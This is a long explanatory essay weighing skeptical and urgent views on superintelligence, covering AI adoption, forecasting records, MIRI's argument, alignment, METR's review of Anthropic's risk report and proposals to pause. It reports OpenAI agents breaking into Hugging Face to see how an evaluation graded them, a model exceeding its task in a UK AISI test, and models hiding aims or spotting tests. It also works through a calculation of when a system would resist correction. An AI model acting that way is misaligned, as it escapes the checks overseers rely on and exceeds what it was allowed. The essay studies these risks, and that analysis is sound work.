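Each of these steps takes time for its own reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 selected the model automatically, so a change to the product increased use when offering a more capable model had not. Habits also change slowly. In American Medical Association surveys, 11 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12 per cent did in 2024.

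Organisations are usually the slowest to adapt. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the last century, despite the enormous cost of keeping it. The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay with electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

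The economic figures for 2026 fit this account quite well. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*), though the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in the third quarter that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026). The historian Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), finds people's adoption of AI so ordinary that it is boring.

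In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because companies that all save money with the same tool may have to pass the savings on to customers. But national figures don't show a large gain either. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

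These figures describe companies that buy AI, but companies that build it face far fewer obstacles to using it. A hospital might take six months to approve a pilot, while a frontier company doesn't even have to wait for a vendor to turn its model into a product. Its researchers are also unusually keen users. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic said that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

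Slow adoption could still hold the laboratories back by limiting their income. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop, and argues that models may not become reliable quickly enough to justify the trillions being invested. If investors came to agree, companies would have less money for chips. Otherwise, slow adoption has little bearing on how fast laboratories improve their models. The essay *ai is not normal technology* likewise argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI resembles earlier technologies.

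Narayanan and Kapoor also split "intelligence" into capability and power, and define power as the ability to change one's environment (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A brilliant adviser without money, staff or legal authority has little power. Narayanan developed this idea in an interview for The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). On this view, people can keep control by deciding what AI systems are allowed to do, even if they cannot perfect the systems' aims.

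Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI would have less of an advantage than its capability suggests, because people can use AI too. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. A machine gains in chess by calculating further ahead, but they argue that good forecasting teams already get close to the limit set by chance and the available data. The writer Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason evolution would have made people optimal forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people's forecasting ability comes from training and tools, not biology.

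Intelligence and power are distinct, but people can quickly give an intelligent system power. A company does so when it gives an agent its passwords, a budget and permission to send email, whatever policy it intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed "leaky" and badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents entirely preventable. If he is right, control is technically feasible, but one of the best-funded companies in the field still failed to achieve it.

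Narayanan and Kapoor's position on recursive self-improvement has shifted. In September 2025 they thought AI research was nowhere close to it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway because the main bottlenecks lay outside the technology. They conceded that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan described the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. He was not very worried about this, and said no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, he and Kapoor joined Rishi Bommasani in starting a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

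### Predictions that were too early and too late

Skeptics also point to the record of failed predictions about AI. In 1958, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years. In 1965, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell attributes such mistakes partly to the assumption that success on a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. She cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

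Newport thinks that after ChatGPT, people who had spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence existed began to assume that it would, without explaining how anybody would build it. They usually say that a slightly smarter AI will build a smarter one, but this doesn't explain how to build the first slightly smarter AI.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much past failures should lower our expectations of superintelligence, if we know nothing except that record. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). AI research dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 it had gone seven decades without producing superintelligence. If each decade counts as one attempt, the chance is still 1/9, or 11 per cent, for the next decade, and 1 − (8/9 × 9/10), or 20 per cent, for the next two. This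 calculation ignores everything that has happened inside the field, including the growth in its budgets.

Skeptical predictions also have a poor record. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen. LeCun doubted in a 2022 interview that a model trained on text could learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, but chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year. Newport wrote in 2025 that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations, and a year later AI was writing most of the code at the frontier companies.

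FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes a University of Pennsylvania paper arguing that the growth in METR's time horizons was about to level off. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that continued the trend. These releases ruled out the plateau predicted in the paper, though growth could still level off later.

*But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from this record that researchers will probably overcome the remaining obstacles. Its examples are recognising pictures, playing Go and holding a conversation, each of which was once beyond AI. These examples are selective, since they include only obstacles that AI has already overcome. In July 2025 the same page listed long-term memory and consistent planning as current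 weaknesses, and long-term memory is still a problem.

The two records mostly concern different kinds of prediction. Simon's prediction that machines would do all human work was too early, while Hut's and LeCun's predictions about particular tasks were too late. Both errors could easily recur when a critic says that AI will not pass a given test for ten years, or when an enthusiast says that passing it will mean AI can do the job.

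### Company interests and distraction

Other critics object to the focus on superintelligence. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the loudest warnings come from people building the systems they warn about, who present themselves as reluctant guardians against catastrophe. This makes them seem indispensable and gives them a reason to ask for vast investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, the public hears less about algorithms that control warehouse workers' movements. O'Sullivan cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned labour and discrimination but put its firmest obligations on the developers of very large models.

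Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the goal of AGI to a group of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism, and those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) also contains an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a system built for a defined purpose, such as translating between two languages, because they know what it should do and under what conditions. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can write an adequate safety test for a system meant to do everything. They conclude that companies should stop trying to build such systems, and many people worried about superintelligence would agree.

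People have good reason to be suspicious when money is at stake. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that METR's report of faster progress at Anthropic came out shortly before the company's stock market listing, for which it sought a $1.4 trillion valuation. An investor could reasonably discount the report because of this timing and Anthropic's redactions.

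It is less clear that talk of extinction helps companies sell anything. LeCun, who has "zero concerns" about extinction, calls such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" because it terrifies the public. He and O'Sullivan think the warnings are misguided, but they disagree about whether the companies benefit. The effect may depend on the audience, since warnings that frighten voters could still impress investors.

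In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, backed calls to slow frontier AI development. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suggest that these executives may be trying to fool the public, but that AI may still be deadly. Similarly, a tobacco company that warned about a rival's cigarettes to win customers would still be right that they cause cancer. Readers who distrust the AI companies can rely more on evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' word, such as a proof that anyone can check by computer.

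Researchers can at least partly test whether talk of superintelligence distracts people from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then rated their concern about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms throughout.

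This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. But the participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments could not measure the effect of years of coverage. They also measured only stated concern, which people can express about one risk without giving up another. But newspapers have limited space on the front page, and a regulator that hires ten specialists in frontier AI may be unable to afford ten labour inspectors.

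O'Sullivan's complaint is mostly about that second kind of attention, from governments and the press. Superintelligence is unlikely to have crowded out much other machine learning research, since scalable oversight accounts for about 0.3 per cent of papers at the leading conferences. To test whether it has displaced other work in government, researchers would need to compare governments' spending and enforcement on present harms before and after they turned to frontier AI, and estimate what they would have done otherwise.

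## Why do others think it urgent?

People who call superintelligence urgent share the view that it has to be made safe before it is running, because people might be unable to correct a machine far more capable than themselves after that. Not all of them expect such a machine soon.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes the case most forcefully. In MIRI's *The Problem*, published in August 2025, its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively in the near term. The argument is a chain of five claims:

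1. Human ability is not a ceiling for machines.
2. AI may pass quickly from human level to far beyond it.
3. Present methods do not ensure that such a system pursues the aims its makers intend.
4. A powerful system with the wrong aims has reason to resist correction.
5. The result might be irreversible.

Small disagreements about each claim compound into large disagreements about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the five claims a 98 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a 0.98⁵, or 90 per cent, chance. At 87 per cent for each claim, the result is 50 per cent, and at 63 per cent it is 10 per cent. These results are close to the risks of extinction stated by MIRI, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, although their figures rest on different conditions and none of them claims to have used this method. The calculation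 is also too strict, because AI that surpassed human ability slowly could still lead to a bad outcome.

### Beyond human level, and how fast

MIRI argues that human intelligence stopped where it did for reasons that don't apply to machines. For example, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a wider canal would make walking harder. By contrast, engineers can often give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started out knowing nothing about the game and played better than any person after three days, without studying human games.

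Even some of MIRI's critics accept this link. The blog Bayesian Investor disputes much of the rest but calls the link an important truth. A better objection is that going beyond human ability may be harder than reaching it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* points to the limits of training data, which make it easier to improve within the human range than to exceed it. AI ability is also uneven, whereas genius requires many skills together. Go is a poor counterexample because a program can play itself millions of times and learn from who wins. The proofs of autumn 2026 also came from a field with reliable checks. The objection is a good reason to expect uneven progress beyond human level, but it gives little reason to expect progress to stop at that level.

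MIRI claims that AI vastly outperforms any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called this false for chess, mathematics, programming, essay writing and recognising dogs in pictures. A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was hyperbole and proposed the milder claim that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually cannot keep up for more than a few years.

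The history of chess supports the commenter's view, since programs could beat ordinary players about thirty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The commenter thought that even three years with AI of roughly human ability would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely. Companies could spend those years studying such systems and using them for safety research. How long the period would last depends partly on whether AI research speeds itself up, which is unsettled.

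### Whether AI has the intended aims

MIRI divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal for the system, and inner alignment means getting the system to pursue the goal its developers chose. Suppose a company wants an AI system to keep customers happy and trains it on survey scores. If the system learns to badger people into giving five stars, outer alignment has failed because the company chose the wrong goal. Inner alignment could fail even if the company had a perfect measure of happiness. If happy customers tended to have short conversations in training, the system may have learned to end conversations quickly, and nobody may notice until a customer with a complicated problem calls.

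MIRI thinks the inner problem is more fundamental, and compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread a creature's genes, but people ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once guided them to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food. The comparison is imperfect because developers can choose the training data, test the result and try again. MIRI accepts that deep learning is less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple solutions first and build on them.

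The best objection to this link is that current models mostly behave as their makers intend. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and posts as evhub, described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thought choosing between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and those of an average human would be a close call. But he was still very worried about later systems.

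The worry is that developers can run tests only while failure is harmless, but need the results to hold when it isn't. A defender of MIRI's essay compared this to raising a dragon in a city. The keepers can spend as long as they like with the young dragon, but what they learn has to hold for an adult that can burn the city down, and they get no second attempt. The commenter who had objected on speed replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. In the commenter's view, a difference between the test and the real situation is dangerous only if it affects the machine's behaviour, so MIRI needs a specific reason to expect trouble.

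With AI there may be such a reason, as the commenter accepted. A system with hidden aims would do best to behave well while people could still stop it, so its good behaviour would reveal little about what it would do later. This concern is harder to dismiss if models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

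Models might also be dangerous even if they rarely have bad aims. Rohan Subramani, in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS 2026), puts the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent even if AI systems do what people intend on the vast majority of inputs. If AI systems carried out a billion tasks a day and one in ten million went badly wrong, there would be a hundred bad failures a day, but a test of 10,000 tasks would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of catching one. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in the same exchange that most of the danger probably comes from systems whose large-scale aims are consistently wrong.

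### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment was very unlikely to run through a model's behaviour unnoticed. It was less confident in its defences, calling it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such a flaw.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the catastrophic risk from misalignment had indeed been low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's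 methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reassurance of this kind does not last as models improve. If a model is safe because it could not carry out a harmful plan, the next model needs a new argument, and METR found the existing one inadequate.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing METR's small staff, its social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic's power to withdraw its access. Such ties are more likely to make reviewers lenient, so they cast more doubt on the finding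 of low risk than on the criticism of the argument. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to become evaluators, which could bias reviews the other way.

AI misbehaviour has already had effects outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that, in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations.

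### Instrumental convergence

The fourth link depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals tend to share the same subgoals. For example, one AI system might have to shorten a hospital's waiting list, another to increase a pension fund's returns and a third to prove a theorem. Each will probably fail if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, and each would do better with more computing power and money. Each therefore has a reason to stay in operation, keep its goal and acquire resources, even without a survival instinct or a love of power. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, an older document that cites Bostrom's 2014 book, concluded that most goals would give a system incentives to deceive its operators and resist attempts to change it.

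A calculation shows why a system's strength matters. Suppose a system's goal has a 10 per cent chance of success if it accepts a correction and a 90 per cent chance if it manages to avoid one. If it tries to avoid the correction and fails, the chance drops to 5 per cent, because its operators will watch it more closely. Let q be the chance that resistance works. Resisting then serves the goal better if

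0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) > 0.1

which is true when q is above about 6 per cent. A weak system with a 1 per cent chance of getting away with it would cooperate, while a stronger one with the same goal and a 20 per cent chance would resist. Cooperation from today's models is therefore compatible with resistance from later ones, even if nothing about their aims has changed.

The calculation assumes that the system chooses actions solely to achieve its goal, and critics can reasonably reject that assumption. MIRI's example of relentless goal pursuit is the chess engine Stockfish, which changes its plans at once when an opponent blocks them. But Stockfish chooses only among chess moves, so it has never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it. Developers might similarly train a general system to penalize disobedience when it compares its options. If that penalty were equivalent to 80 percentage points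 of success, resisting would never be worthwhile in the example, even if it were certain to work.

MIRI answers that a system useful for long projects has to keep overcoming obstacles, and that correction is another obstacle. It also doubts that developers could give the system a lasting dislike of disobedience or verify that they had. The fourth link therefore depends on the third, because if developers could reliably give a system the aims they chose, they could include a willingness to accept correction.

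Agents that use computers have far more options than a chess engine. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Internet access was a subgoal, useful for getting a better score. That fits instrumental convergence on a small scale, but it doesn't show that the agents would have resisted being shut down. Many safety researchers treated the incident as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between safety researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

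### Whether people could recover

MIRI asks readers to picture superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, getting through about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects such a nation to defeat humanity as a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century. It might do so out of indifference rather than hatred, by using the land, energy and materials people need to live.

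MIRI accepts that physical experiments would slow these scientists down, but thinks they would rely on simulation and on very small machines or organisms that can be tested quickly. Others expect the delays to matter more. Conitzer points out that even Anthropic, a company known for its high expectations of AI, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

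Another objection draws on the economic principle of comparative advantage, which holds that a party that is better at everything can still gain from trading with a weaker one. An AI system that was a thousand times better than people at research but only ten times better at farming would gain by concentrating on research and buying any food it needed from people. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. Trade can benefit both sides, but the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger side won't take what it wants.

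A mistake could also become irreversible gradually. MIRI warns that the more an economy relies on AI, the more it costs to shut AI down. If hospitals, power grids and payment systems all ran on the same family of models, a government might find a serious fault and still be unable to switch them off. This scenario doesn't require superweapons, so the point about slow experiments barely affects it. But people would have years in which they could notice the problem and keep alternatives working.

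Some people who reject the chain still expect serious harm. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more afraid that people will use AI to oppress and kill other people. This would only require the AI to do as it was told.

### Starting before the danger is certain

A reader who doubts every link might still want research to begin now. Slate Star Codex, a blog by Scott Alexander, gives the argument in five steps, none of which includes a date. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI, and later AI far above that level. Such AI will eventually be so powerful that our existence depends on its goals. Useful research on those goals is possible today. It would therefore be unwise to wait until the need is clear and present.

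Suppose the necessary research will take fifteen years, and unmistakable signs of danger will appear five years before superintelligence does. Anyone who waits for the signs will finish ten years too late, whenever superintelligence arrives. Suppose also that superintelligence has a 40 per cent chance of arriving within fifteen years and a 55 per cent chance within twenty. Starting in five years instead of today then lowers researchers' chance of finishing in time from 60 per cent to 45 per cent, even though superintelligence in this example will probably not arrive in the next fifteen years.

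The best-known answer came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. On this view, the problem is remote, and nobody can do much about it until far more advanced AI exists. The second point is the more serious objection, because the numbers above assume that early research is as useful as later research. If a year of research on today's systems achieved only a tenth as much as a year on superintelligent ones, a five-year head start would save six months.

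In his book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This is a good answer to the objection that superintelligence is too far off to worry about, and a stronger one since several companies announced that building it was their goal.

Russell's reply is less complete on whether early work helps. Engineers can test an air supply on Earth because they know what Martian air is like, but nobody knows how a superintelligence will work. Research on current models has found faults, such as reward hacking, that people could only speculate about in 2015. Yet a leading method from the automated weak-to-strong experiment did not clearly carry over from small models to a commercial one. Conitzer quotes Russell's remark that researchers were only beginning to understand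 even the simplest real decision-making systems, and doubts that they understand them much better in 2026. If he is right, that is a reason to start early, but not to expect to finish soon.

### The warnings of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, is the most widely signed warning from inside the industry, with 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier companies. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They fear that automated research could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Sutskever commented when signing that the effort has to be international and done well, since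 a bad implementation could make things worse.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at over 10 per cent. Newport expressed dismay at that statement in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

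Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent the AI safety technique called debate and was later chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, wants a pause now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He doesn't claim that the figure is precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he thinks nobody will settle until it is too late to change course, so people will have to act while still uncertain. Irving told Tom Reed that he expected full superintelligence in two to three years. He also complained that company chiefs would consider only steps they did not have to take alone.

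In September, Amodei called for companies to pace frontier AI development together and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so it matters mostly if other companies follow.

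### How much insiders' warnings are worth

People inside the companies have used models that the public has not, and they see how well monitoring works from day to day. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models knowing they are being tested was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". That is useful evidence for the third link. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. A researcher who trains today's models has no more experience than anyone else to draw on when judging whether a superintelligence would resist correction or could defeat humanity.

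Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, so skeptics had reason to suspect that employees' warnings were advertising. His own case does not fit that suspicion well, because he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Conitzer believes that many of the employees who speak out are sincere.

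Sincere people can still reason in ways that suit their employer. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's statement that Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed itself the only responsible laboratory. Amodei's defence is that a company can best raise the whole industry's standards when it is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin, who listed conduct that he thought contradicted Anthropic's warnings, including $500 billion of computing deals and the end of its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and that the policy change gave necessary flexibility, and he listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict biological safeguards.

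Selection bias is harder to correct for than financial interest, because the press covers researchers who leave out of fear of superintelligence but not those who leave for ordinary reasons. The 1,386 signatures also don't show how many employees declined to sign. Still, the signatories include chief scientists of rival companies, so one firm's culture can't explain the concern. Their agreement is a good reason to believe that AI research is close to being automated and that oversight is lagging behind. The 10 and 50 per cent figures deserve less weight, since they depend on the later links in the chain, which nobody has been able to test.

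### Proposals to slow or stop

The mildest proposals, such as the one in *Pacing the Frontier*, would create the means to slow development without using them yet. MIRI wants governments to build an international "off switch" by tracking the relevant chips, confining advanced AI work to a few monitored sites and deciding in advance who could order a shutdown. It also wants them to use it to impose a worldwide halt until people know how to align superintelligence. Bayesian Investor objects that a halt would be expensive and risky. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. *Reason*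 magazine reported that November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.
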